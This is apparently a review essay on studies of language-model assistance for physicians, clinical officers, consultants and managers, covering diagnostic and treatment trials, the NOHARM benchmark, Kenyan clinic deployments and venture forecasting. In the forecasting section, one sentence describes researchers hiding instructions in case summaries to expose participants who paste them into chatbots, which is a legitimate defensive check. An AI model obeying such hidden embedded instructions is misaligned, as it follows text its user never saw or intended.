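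The endocrinology study includes doctors with a wider range of seniority, but its design is weaker. In *Human–AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent*, Huang, Ling and colleagues (2026) built PULSE, a medical model that also searches the research literature, and tested it on 82 real cases of rare hormonal and related diseases. PULSE put the right diagnosis first in 57.3% of them. Residents working unaided averaged 23.4%, junior specialists averaged 34.6%, and the one senior specialist scored 65.9%.

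Five junior specialists then looked at PULSE's answers and diagnosed the cases again, and their scores rose to between 47.6% and 56.1%. Another three junior specialists and three residents saw PULSE's answers from the start. The residents scored between 48.8% and 62.2%, so at least one beat PULSE. These scores are far above the average for unaided residents, but that average seems to come from five other residents, and the paper doesn't describe any random assignment. Huang and colleagues give no interval for the effect of assistance. They also didn't test the senior specialist with PULSE, so the study can't show whether it helps someone who is already as accurate as the model.

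Orthopaedic physicians improved by a similar amount. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), 27 intermediate and 15 senior physicians diagnosed 40 rare diseases from short symptom descriptions. Later the same day, they saw the answers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and diagnosed all 40 again. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) also made a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and found that the accuracy of 46 dermatology physicians rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. If physicians in these studies also held back on their first answers, the reported gains are too large.

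The table can be read across but not down, because each study used its own cases and scoring.

| Study | What counts | Unaided | Assisted | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 | Rubric score (median) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues, GPT-5 | Right diagnosis in top three | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues, GPT-4o | Right diagnosis in top three | 62.3% | 74.6% | No clear difference from physicians |
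| Huang and colleagues, PULSE, five junior specialists | Right diagnosis first | 34.6% | 47.6–56.1% | 57.3% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, intermediate physicians | Right diagnosis first | 42.2% | 68.8% | 90% |
| Li and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, senior physicians | Right diagnosis first | 58.7% | 83.3% | 90% |

The largest gain in a randomised trial comes from Pakistan. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* describes a trial with 60 licensed physicians. According to Bentegeac and colleagues, those with a model scored 71.4% and those without it 42.6%, an adjusted difference of 27.5 points. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that a course in using AI helped produce this result. The trial can't show whether it did, because all 60 physicians had taken the course and only access to the model differed.

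### What do the pooled estimates add?

*The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and 7,274 case evaluations. Across these studies, assistance improved accuracy by a Hedges' g of 0.20, with an interval from 0.12 to 0.29. Hedges' g is the difference between two groups' mean scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, which allows comparison of studies that use different scales.

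To get a feel for the size, take the GPT-4 trial. When Goh and colleagues planned it, they assumed a standard deviation of 16.2 points, so an effect of 0.20 would be about 3 points:

0.20 × 16.2 ≈ 3.2

The trial of 50 physicians estimated a difference of 2 points, but it was designed to detect a difference of 8. Its null result is therefore compatible with the pooled benefit, which a trial that small would usually miss.

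On a task where each answer is right or wrong, a g of 0.20 is roughly the difference between 50% and 59% correct. Converting the newer trials' accuracy figures the same way gives a g of about 0.46 for the kidney specialists and 0.32 for the simulated consultations. Tretow and colleagues' search ended in June 2025, before either trial was published. The two results suggest that the pooled figure is too low for the conditions in those trials, though two studies are too few to establish a trend.

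In a stricter review, *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched up to the same month but accepted only ten peer-reviewed studies, of which just two had comparable figures for diagnostic or interpretive accuracy. Together, these two gave a risk ratio of 1.59, which means 59% more correct answers with the model, but the interval, 0.08 to 32.74, is too wide to be a useful guide to the effect. For scores that combine diagnosis and management, again from two studies, the gain was 4.88 points (0.65 to 9.12). The prediction interval, the range in which the effect in a new setting would probably fall, ran from −31.65 to 41.42.

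So the average benefit is probably real but modest, and it is a poor guide to what any particular hospital should expect. Even the average could be inflated, since researchers and journals may be quicker to publish positive results. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on second opinions from models, notes that the risk of this publication bias remains substantial. Some null results are still published. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which Prof. Valmed, a model that European regulators have cleared for medical use, saved time on each case but didn't make the diagnoses more accurate.

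### Why do the results vary so much?

The simplest reason is that the kidney specialists had more to gain. They were right 37% of the time without help, and GPT-5 was 40 points ahead of them. The American generalists already scored 74% on their rubric without help, and GPT-4 was 16 points ahead. Physicians in the two trials may even have closed the same share of the gap with the model. Closing half the gap in the GPT-4 trial would be a gain of 8 points, which is the top of that trial's interval.

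Cusacovich and colleagues looked for this pattern within their own study. The assistant appeared to raise accuracy by 43.9 points on the hardest quarter of cases and to lower it by 7.7 points on the easiest quarter. At least part of this is an artefact, because they rated a case as hard if the unassisted physicians often got it wrong, and there were only about three unassisted attempts per case. Suppose the assistant had no effect, and every physician had a 65% chance of being right on every case. All three unassisted physicians would happen to be right on about 27% of the cases, and these would count as the easiest. Assisted physicians would still get 65% of them right, so the assistant would seem to lower accuracy from 100% to 65%. On the cases that all three happened to miss, it would seem to raise accuracy from 0% to 65%.

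The same problem affects their finding that the weakest physicians gained most, because they measured physicians' ability from the same unassisted answers. They sensibly treat both findings as exploratory.

The rarity of a disease is a better measure of difficulty because it doesn't depend on how the participants did. On diseases that affect fewer than one person in 100,000, the junior endocrinologists averaged 25.6% unaided, and the five who then saw PULSE's answers all ended up between 46.7% and 50%. But the same five gained between 10 and 35 points on the least rare diseases. The junior endocrinologists scored lower on rarer diseases when unaided, but rarity didn't clearly change how much the model helped. The five's nearly identical final scores on the rarest diseases suggest that they were mostly adopting PULSE's answers.

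Physicians' experience doesn't reliably predict how much they gain either. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a review of 52 clinical studies of medical AI of all kinds, found that junior clinicians benefit more than senior ones. In the orthopaedic study, though, senior physicians gained 25 points and intermediate ones 27. Bentegeac and colleagues found no significant difference by experience, although their trial was too small to rule out a difference.

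Some of the larger gains also come from comparisons with physicians who had nothing to consult. The control group in the GPT-4 trial could use Google and UpToDate, but the kidney specialists' control group had no such resources. Cusacovich and colleagues told physicians not to use outside aids in either condition, and Li and colleagues banned textbooks and websites until both rounds were over. The last three studies therefore partly measure the value of having any help at all. A nephrologist with a good reference work might have gained less from GPT-5.

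It isn't possible to say how much of the improvement since 2023 comes from better models, because none of these studies gave physicians the same cases in the same format with both a weaker and a stronger model. Stronger models do give more right answers. On the 40 orthopaedic cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 90% of the time and DeepSeek-V3.2, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, 67.5%. But the physicians who gained so little from GPT-4 could also have got many right answers from it. *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial prompted by Goh and colleagues' result, found gains with a customised version of GPT-4, even though its control group had conventional resources.

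### Who took the history?

A vignette makes diagnosis easier because someone has already questioned and examined the patient, decided which findings were worth recording, and written them down in order. In *Can GPT-4 Improve Diagnostic Reasoning?* (Handler, 2024), Jason Hom, one of the researchers on the GPT-4 trial, said that the trial's cases were clean and that real situations are messier. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) counted 4,609 clinical studies of language models, of which only 1,048 used data from real patients.

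In the simulated consultations, the assistant had only the information that came up in the physician's conversation with the patient. It would not have information about a recent trip abroad, for example, if the physician didn't ask and the patient didn't mention it. Its main suggestion was wrong in 98 of the 260 consultations. Cusacovich and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy between the assistant and the physicians, whether or not the physicians could see its suggestions.

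This fits the idea that much of a model's lead on vignettes depends on a human having gathered the facts, but the study is too small to establish it. The odds ratio comparing unassisted physicians with the model was 0.56, with an interval from 0.20 to 1.59, so the model could have been much better than the physicians or somewhat worse. GPT-4o is also weaker than GPT-5, and a model that did well on vignettes might take a better history itself. An audit flagged 16 consultations in which the simulated patient strayed from its role, though excluding them changed the result little.

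An assistant that listens can suggest a question the physician has missed, which a model reading a vignette can't do. Cusacovich and colleagues didn't measure the effect of the suggested questions separately from that of the suggested diagnoses.

### Did physicians have to ask?

Physicians in the kidney, hormone and orthopaedic studies received a finished answer, whereas those in the GPT-4 trial had to decide what to type into an empty chat window. According to Handler, many of them used GPT-4 like a search engine. Goh and colleagues suggested that ready-made prompts or training in prompting might help.

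Physicians who pasted the whole case into the chatbot did not score higher than those who told it less, which suggests that poor questions were not the main problem. In *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025) used chat logs to sort cases by what the physician had given the model: the whole vignette, selected passages, a summary or just a short query. No approach was associated with higher scores in either of the two trials they studied. They had usable logs and scores for 95 cases from 22 of the physicians in the GPT-4 trial, and they added 158 cases from a later trial on treatment decisions.

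This is decent evidence against the simplest version of the prompting explanation, but it isn't conclusive. Physicians chose their own approach, and those who pasted in the whole case may have done so when they were stuck. Siden and colleagues also couldn't reliably classify the instructions that physicians gave along with the case, so GPT-4 might still have given better answers to the researchers' prompt than to the physicians' prompts.

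The radiology trial *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* varied the explanation that came with a model's diagnosis, and its results suggest that the form of the answer matters too. But even with a finished answer from GPT-5, the kidney specialists failed to correct about half of their correctable mistakes. Siden and colleagues suspect that what physicians do with an answer matters more than how much of the case they type in.

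## Does assistance improve treatment decisions, and does the gain survive in real clinics?

A diagnosis is usually a matter of fact, but there is often no single correct decision about what to do next. Suppose a scan happens to show a two-centimetre lump with a high chance of being cancer in the upper part of a hospital patient's lung. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025) point out in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* that the best plan depends on the patient. Someone who is unlikely to come back may need a biopsy straight away, while someone who will keep appointments can have it later as an outpatient. A patient who doesn't want an invasive procedure could have another kind of scan first. For a patient with a limited life expectancy, repeating the scan from time to time may be enough.

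A plan can also do harm by leaving something out. A physician treating a bladder infection may choose the right antibiotic but forget to tell the patient which symptoms mean she should come back. A panel scoring a treatment plan has to decide which actions are acceptable, which are harmful and how much each omission matters. The scores depend heavily on those decisions, so the scoring rules need more attention here than they did for diagnosis.

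### Ninety-two physicians and five grey areas

Goh and colleagues ran this trial between November 2023 and April 2024, partly alongside their smaller trial of GPT-4 for diagnosis. Of the 92 American physicians, 67 were fully qualified and 25 were residents. Half of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their normal resources. Everyone had an hour to work through up to five vignettes adapted from a podcast series about cases with no clear right answer. Physicians saw each case in stages and couldn't change an answer once they had seen the next stage.

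For each case, five experts listed everything they would accept as reasonable. The lists were long, so a low percentage doesn't mean a poor plan. One case, about a 72-year-old who develops an irregular heartbeat after gallbladder surgery, was worth 23 points, and the researchers give sample answers that earned 21 and 8.

Physicians with GPT-4 averaged 43.0% and those without it 35.7%. After adjusting for differences between physicians and between cases, the estimated gain was 6.5 points (95% interval 2.7 to 10.2). GPT-4 alone averaged 43.7%, so the study found augmentation (assisted physicians did better than unassisted ones) but no sign of synergy (they did not do better than GPT-4 alone). However, the researchers ran GPT-4 only five times on each case, and the interval for the difference between GPT-4 alone and assisted physicians runs from 7 points in the physicians' favour to 9 points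 in GPT-4's.

The data don't support the conclusion that GPT-4 helps with treatment but not with diagnosis. The same team's diagnosis trial found a gain of only 2 points, but the two trials' intervals overlap heavily. Within the treatment trial, the gain was 12 points on questions about diagnosis and 6 on questions about management.

Physicians with GPT-4 also took longer, about 13.4 minutes per case compared with 11.5, but this explains little of their 6.5-point lead. Each extra minute was associated with about 0.6 more points, so two minutes would account for roughly 1.2 points. Answer length explains more of the lead, since adjusting for it reduced the gain to 3.7 points (0.7 to 6.7). That adjustment may remove some of the real benefit, because a physician who adds a useful blood test at GPT-4's suggestion also writes a longer answer.

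However, the rubric took no marks off for wrong answers, so physicians could raise their scores by making more suggestions. As a rough check, one researcher rated every answer for possible harm without knowing which group it came from. He judged that 7.7% of answers from the GPT-4 group and 7.5% from the other group could cause severe harm. The extra suggestions don't seem to have made the plans more dangerous, but there is no evidence that GPT-4 made them safer.

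### How NOHARM counts mistakes

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) introduced a test that penalises both harmful advice and omissions. A fully revised version, released in July 2026, includes a randomised trial of physicians. The cases come from electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician writes to a specialist about a patient and the specialist answers from the medical record. In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma has had a serious reaction to an infusion of her cancer drug. She wants to continue the drug, and her physician asks whether she can.

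The researchers narrowed 4,356 consultations at Stanford from 2023 and 2024 to 100 cases, ten from each of ten specialties. They changed details to protect patients' identities, and specialists checked that each case still made sense. The cases are messier than ordinary vignettes because real physicians wrote the questions, often with distracting or missing details.

To build the rubric, they asked eight models for good and bad suggestions on every case. After they merged duplicates, 4,249 options remained. Three physicians, at least two of them specialists, then rated each option from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more means that a good plan should include the action, and a rating of 3 or less means that it shouldn't. The further the rating is from the middle, the more the action counts:

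| Rating | What goes wrong | Possible harm | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Leaving it out | Severe | 24 |
| 8 | Leaving it out | Moderate | 8 |
| 7 | Leaving it out | Mild | 1 |
| 4–6 | Nothing clear either way | Uncertain | 1/3 |
| 3 | Doing it | Mild | 1 |
| 2 | Doing it | Moderate | 8 |
| 1 | Doing it | Severe | 24 |

A plan's *recall* is the weighted share of the appropriate actions that it includes. Its *precision* is the weighted share of its recommendations that are appropriate, counting only those that match something on the list. The final score, called F1, combines the two:

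F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

In a hypothetical case with five appropriate actions, one action has a weight of 24, two have a weight of 8 each and two have a weight of 1 each, for a total of 42.

| Plan | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most important action and one with weight 8 | 100% | 32/42 = 76% | 86% |
| Everything except the most important action | 100% | 18/42 = 43% | 60% |
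| All five, plus a harmful action with weight 8 | 42/50 = 84% | 100% | 91% |

Missing the one crucial step lowers a plan's score far more than missing several minor ones, which seems right. But the long plan with a moderately harmful suggestion scores higher than the short plan with nothing harmful.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent general and medical models, along with four products that search the medical literature before answering. Following a system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

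### What physicians did with GPT-5.4

In April 2026, the researchers gave some of these cases to 101 fully qualified American generalists, mostly in internal, family or emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six cases, two in each of three conditions:

- *Conventional resources*, such as internet search and reference works, with no AI tools
- *AI-assisted*, with a chat window for GPT-5.4, OpenAI's model and the strongest on the test at the time
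- *Any resource*, including other chatbots and commercial medical AI products

The researchers varied the order of the conditions to limit carryover. The study produced 606 plans, 202 per condition. Software scored them with the same rubric used for the models' answers, and its judgments agreed with physicians' about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

In the randomised comparison, which used realistic questions and a recent model, physicians scored higher in both conditions that allowed AI than with conventional resources (p < 0.05 for each after correction for multiple comparisons). Wu and colleagues call the gains modest.

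Only 72 of the 101 physicians ever sent the study's chatbot a message, and they averaged 1.8 messages on the cases where they did. When the researchers compared plans by whether the physician had actually used AI, the gap was larger (p < 0.001). But AI use wasn't randomized, and more diligent physicians may have been more likely to use it, so the study can't show how much of this gap the model caused.

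Wu and colleagues call this second comparison exploratory and non-causal in their methods, but write in their discussion that physicians who declined the model missed much of the benefit. AMBOSS, whose product scored highest among the AI systems at 86.15%, goes further in *Independent benchmark* (2026), saying that patient safety depends on whether clinicians use such a tool at all. The trial can't support that claim because it scored written plans and followed no patients.

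Even physicians who used GPT-5.4 left out many appropriate actions it had suggested. As a group, assisted physicians scored below many models working alone. The researchers calculated that if each physician had added all of GPT-5.4's recommendations to her own plan, including any bad ones, the combined plans would have outscored both the physicians' actual plans and GPT-5.4's advice in those same conversations.

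The physicians' plans combined with GPT-5.4's advice scored higher than the advice alone, so the physicians must have contributed some appropriate actions that the advice lacked. This is a promising sign of synergy but doesn't prove it, for two reasons. First, nobody actually worked by combining the two, and joining two lists tends to raise a score that gives so much weight to omissions. Second, the comparison is with GPT-5.4 *as the physicians used it*, often after a single message. GPT-5.4 might have covered more if it had received the whole case and an instruction to be thorough.

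### Does the scoring favour models?

Assistance improves treatment decisions to some extent, but as in the diagnosis trial, a model may gain marks by writing out what a busy physician takes for granted. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their software often scored an action as missing when the plan implied but did not state it. Many of the omissions were about counselling and follow-up, which physicians may not have seen as part of the answer. The panel also ignored financial costs, so an unnecessary test lost marks only if it was medically inappropriate or matched one of the uncertain options.

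Results from the benchmark's first version are consistent with this. PPC Land's *Stanford study finds AI medical models make severe clinical errors* reports that the average model beat ten internists by 15.6 points on completeness, meaning it listed more of the appropriate actions. It showed no difference from them on restraint, the measure of avoiding inappropriate actions.

A length limit wouldn't fix another problem. Eight models wrote the options, so physicians got no credit for a good idea that none of the models had included. This probably didn't happen often, because the models produced a median of 179 options per case before merging. But relying on model-written options favors models and, to a smaller degree, assisted physicians, because advice from GPT-5.4 is more likely to match a list that similar models wrote.

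To reduce bias, the researchers gave the physicians almost the same instructions as the models, including a request for completeness, and asked the models for only 200 words in one version of the test. A penalty for very long answers barely changed the ranking of the models. This supports the comparisons between models, but not those between models and people, who write differently. Completeness also has value in these cases, since a missing test or warning can hurt a patient. Comparing assisted with unaided physicians is more reliable than comparing physicians with models, because both groups are people typing plans under the same conditions.

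### A safety check in Nairobi

All of these physicians were writing about patients they would never see. Brodeur, who co-wrote a 2026 *Science* study in which a model did well against physicians, argues in DHInsights that it is time to test whether such models improve physicians' decisions in clinical settings. Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, had already started testing this.

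*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship and treat patients on their own. The study randomly assigned half of the clinical officers at each clinic to receive AI Consult, a tool that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o. OpenAI also funded the study, and the research team came from Penda and OpenAI.

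AI Consult runs automatically whenever the clinician finishes a part of the patient's record, but she still makes every decision. GPT-4o reviews the notes so far and returns a colour. Green means no concerns, yellow offers advice that she can open or ignore, and red opens a warning that she has to acknowledge before continuing.

The researchers asked 108 outside physicians to rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. The raters didn't know the study involved an AI tool. The error rates below cover the main study period and are calculated from the error reductions and the numbers of visits per error avoided that Korom and colleagues report.

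| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 50% | 13% (7 to 18) |

The tool prevented about one treatment error in every 14 visits. But raters still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where it was used. This could reflect poor care, strict raters or both. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed only somewhat more often than they would by chance.

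The raters saw only what the clinicians wrote, and clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes (about 600 characters against 490 by the end). The biggest improvement was in history-taking, where a fuller note can look like a better examination. Longer notes can't easily explain all of the improvement, since the raters also found fewer wrong medicines in the visits with AI Consult. Those visits also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0.

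Patients reported little difference. When Penda called them eight days later, 3.8% of those who had seen a clinician with the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others (p = 0.23). Only about 39% answered. Whether patients sought care elsewhere is a poor guide to the quality of treatment. They were less likely to do so after a visit in which a rater thought the medicine was inappropriate (7.9%) than after one with only appropriate medicines (12.3%). Korom and colleagues suggest that patients wanted medicine and were happier when they got it.

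### Getting clinicians to use it

An earlier version of AI Consult worked more like a chatbot. Clinicians had to click a button to ask for feedback, and they did so in only about 60% of visits. Even when the feedback was correct, they often didn't act on it. Penda therefore made the checks automatic, but if the advice came only when the patient left for the pharmacy, the clinician had already explained the treatment and found it awkward to change it. Clinicians also began to ignore alerts when the tool raised too many.

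Penda moved the checks to earlier points in the visit and loosened the criteria for red alerts where they required more history than the clinics normally record. It also added the green tick, because without it clinicians waited in case a warning appeared. After launch, staff observing clinicians at work found that responses were arriving too slowly to be useful, and engineers cut the average wait to under three seconds.

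Penda tracked how many visits ended with a red alert unresolved, running the tool silently for clinicians without access. At first the rate was 35–40% in both groups, so showing clinicians the warnings had made almost no difference. Managers then recruited respected colleagues to promote the tool, coached clinicians individually and told each one how they ranked against their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed around 40% among the others.

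The estimated reduction in treatment errors rose from 4% in the first month to 13% in the following seven weeks. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching, which is plausible, but the intervals overlap and the software also became faster during the first month. A clinician who knows that her manager is counting GPT-4o's red alerts may also learn to write notes that avoid them. This could partly explain why the share of visits that *started* with a red alert fell from 45% to 35%, which the researchers take as a sign that clinicians were learning.

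### What happened to the patients

The strongest evidence about patients comes from a later trial in the same network that was designed to measure their outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report on 9,691 patients enrolled at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult. Researchers called the patients after 3 and 14 days and reached nearly all of them. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical guidance but had no role in the trial's design or analysis.

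The main outcome was *treatment failure* within 14 days, meaning that the patient returned with the same problem, needed unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffered another harm such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing whether the clinician had the tool. They counted 102 failures among the 4,693 patients whose clinicians had it (2.2%) and 94 among the 4,654 whose clinicians did not (2.0%).

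After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, with an interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction probably changed because the mix of clinics differed between the two groups. One clinic, Zimmerman, accounted for 23% of patients in the AI Consult group and 9% in the group without it. If treatment fails more often at clinics like Zimmerman, the raw figures make the tool look worse than it is. The adjusted result is the better estimate, but it is compatible with no effect.

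The panel also reviewed 2,000 sets of notes. The odds of an appropriate diagnosis and of an appropriate treatment plan were both 1.7 times as high with AI Consult. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* presents this as better decision-making. But when the researchers counted specific actions, they found no clear improvement. Clinicians with the tool were no more likely to diagnose high blood pressure (4.7% of eligible adults with the tool, 5.5% without) or to use antibiotics correctly for fever. Some of these comparisons included few patients, though the one for blood pressure had more than 2,700 in each group. AI Consult may have helped with other conditions, or it may have improved the notes more than the care.

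Clinicians also passed up a lot of good advice. The panel judged 92% of the 1,000 red alerts it examined to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought their choice was justified only 28% of the time. Clinicians in this trial, unlike those in the earlier study, had no extra incentives to use the tool.

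The control group may also have benefited from AI Consult. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended, so some of the clinicians working without the tool had probably just used it for weeks. If they learned anything lasting from it, the difference between the groups would shrink.

The trial was too small to find a modest benefit. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which would have been remarkable for a tool that comments on clinicians' notes. Their adjusted estimate corresponds to a fall from about 2.0% to 1.5%. Under their assumptions about how much patients of the same clinician resemble each other, a trial would need about 40,000 patients to detect that reliably. For hospital admissions and deaths, which were much rarer, it would need more than 100,000.

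Some benefits would also take longer than two weeks to appear. Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer at one of the clinics, heard a whoosh in an infant's chest that could mean a heart defect. She credits AI Consult with helping her catch something she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and started treatment. If Njeri had sent the child home, the child might well have seemed healthy during a phone call 14 days later.

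## Does assistance help managers, consultants and other analysts?

Managers often get worse feedback on their judgment than physicians do. A company that follows bad advice may still grow because its whole market is growing, and nobody sees how it would have done with better advice. Researchers therefore score business judgment on substitutes for everyday decisions, such as cases with known answers, predictions of which ventures will raise money, and plans rated by experts. In the best-known experiment, which used a case, consultants with a language model did worse than those without one.

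### A case built to mislead the model

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants, most of them early in their careers, at Boston Consulting Group, a large management consulting firm. The "jagged frontier" means that a model can do one task well and fail at another that looks just as hard to a person.

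About half the consultants invented a shoe for a neglected market and wrote up to 18 short pieces about it, from a list of ideas to a press release. Those with GPT-4 finished more pieces, worked faster and scored higher (about 5.8 out of 10, versus 4.4 without it). But none of the pieces had a right answer, so the exercise tested ideas and writing more than judgment.

The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. They had financial data in a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. The researchers tested the case several times beforehand to make sure people couldn't solve it by pasting everything into GPT-4.

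Participants were randomly assigned to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 plus training videos and documents on how to prompt it.

| Group | Consultants | Right brand | Average time | Coherence of the advice (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and training | 125 | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The two GPT-4 groups combined got about 35% of answers wrong, compared with 15.5% for consultants working without GPT-4, a difference of 19 percentage points. The consultants knew this kind of work well, since the firm uses similar cases in job interviews, and good performance could help their bonuses.

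Training in prompting didn't help consultants on the case, and it may have made them do worse. The trained group was right less often than the group that had GPT-4 without training, but a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 1 percentage point better to 22 points worse. On the shoe tasks, the same training slightly raised people's marks. Both results would make sense if the training led people to rely more on GPT-4, which would help when its output was good and hurt when it wasn't. The trained consultants also spent the least time on the case, so they may have read the interviews less carefully.

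The last column of the table is the most worrying for anyone who reviews such work. The graders who rated coherence didn't know which brand was right, and they preferred the advice of consultants who had used GPT-4, even when it was wrong. The published averages and adjusted effects imply that wrong advice written with GPT-4 scored about 7 out of 10, compared with about 6 for right advice written without it. A client who judged by how well the argument read would often have chosen the wrong advice.

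This was a single case, and the researchers chose it because GPT-4 would struggle with it. The result shows that a model can make skilled professionals worse at a task in their own field, but not how often this happens in ordinary consulting work. The 19-point drop is therefore not an estimate of the average effect of using GPT-4.

The model is also more than three years old. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested recent models on 615 questions from 238 business school cases and graded the answers with checklists derived from the instructors' solutions. The best models scored above 87%, counting partial credit, and fewer than 7% of the questions were too hard for every leading model. A current model might well pick the right brand. But these questions weren't designed to mislead a model, so the scores don't show how often a current model would still miss a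 decisive remark in interview notes.

### Thirty live ventures

Predicting which ventures will raise money has a big advantage over analyzing a case, because the predictions can be checked against real results instead of an answer someone wrote. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde, 2026) used 30 American technology projects on Kickstarter, a website where people pledge money to products that don't exist yet. Between 31 October and 2 November 2025, while all 30 were still collecting pledges, people and models predicted which would raise the most money. The researchers put the predictions in a public archive before the results came in. The projects had also launched after the models' training data ended, so the results couldn't have been in that data.

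Everyone worked from the same summaries of about 500 words. GPT-5 wrote them from the project pages, leaving out names, the money raised so far and backers' comments.

Each of 19 models compared 30 projects in pairs. Every pair appeared in both orders to cancel any preference for the project shown first, so each model made 30 × 29 = 870 comparisons. For each comparison, the model wrote a short analysis and picked a winner. Counting the wins gave that model's ranking of the projects.

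The main human group was 346 employed managers, recruited through Prolific, who said they had experience evaluating business alternatives. Each manager judged three pairs, and the researchers merged the choices into one ranking. The researchers also hid instructions in the summaries that would leave signs in the answer if someone pasted the text into a chatbot, and they excluded anyone they caught.

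The other human group was three current students or recent graduates of a leading MBA program, with backgrounds in fields such as investment banking and venture capital. They ranked all 30 projects on paper, on camera and without any technology.

### From a rank correlation to a share of pairs

The main score is Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which compares each project's predicted place with its actual place:

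ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of projects. A perfect ranking scores 1, a random one scores about 0, and an exactly reversed one scores −1. Suppose four ventures finish in the order A, B, C, D, and two people try to predict it:

| Predicted order | Squared differences | ρ | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, A, C, D | 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2 | 0.8 | 5 of 6 (83%) |
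| B, C, D, A | 9 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 12 | −0.2 | 3 of 6 (50%) |

The share of pairs is easier to grasp, because it is the chance of picking the better of two ventures. It has no exact formula in terms of ρ, which punishes one big misplacement more than several small ones, so the researchers counted the pairs directly. But if the scores behind the rankings are roughly bell-shaped, a good approximation is:

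share of pairs = 1/2 + arcsin(2 × sin(πρ/6)) / π

For the best model's ρ of 0.74, this gives 77%, close to the 79% that the researchers counted. For the best person's ρ of 0.45, it gives 65%. The paper's results section reports 67% for that person, but its introduction and discussion give about 60%, which would require a ρ of only about 0.30. The 67% is almost certainly right, so the gap between the best model and the best person was about 12 percentage points rather than 19.

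| Who ranked the projects | ρ | Pairs in the right order | Share of the top five's money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), the best model | 0.74 | 79% | Over 83% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% | 50% |
| 346 managers, merged | 0.19 | 56% | 85% |
| Weakest investor | 0.04 | 52% | Under 50% |
| Random guessing | 0 | 50% | 19% |

The managers' ranking was not clearly better than chance. This is a poor result, because each project's place depended on at least 58 votes, so careless votes should have partly cancelled out. Gemini's lead over the managers is too large to explain by luck (p = 0.001). Its lead over the best investor is less certain (p = 0.063), and Gemini was the best of 19 models, so luck probably contributed to its score. The average model, which is a fairer comparison, scored about 0.51, still slightly above the best of the three investors.

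The results look different in the last column, which shows how much money a forecaster's five favourites raised as a share of what the five most successful projects raised. By this measure the managers did as well as many of the models and much better than the investors. But a ring for controlling a computer raised about $482,000 and a modular vacuum cleaner about $429,000, together 78% of the top five's money. Nobody could score above 67% without having both among their five favourites. The managers' merged ranking had both, while the best investor missed at least one. A difference of one product is weak evidence that the managers are better at picking winners, though a real investor's returns can depend on such a miss.

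### Why did adding a person not help?

Csaszar and colleagues also report that teams of a person and a model didn't beat the best model. The researchers created these teams after everyone had finished, by putting the person's and the model's scores on a common scale and averaging them. The best investor therefore never saw Gemini's ranking and couldn't question it or change either answer.

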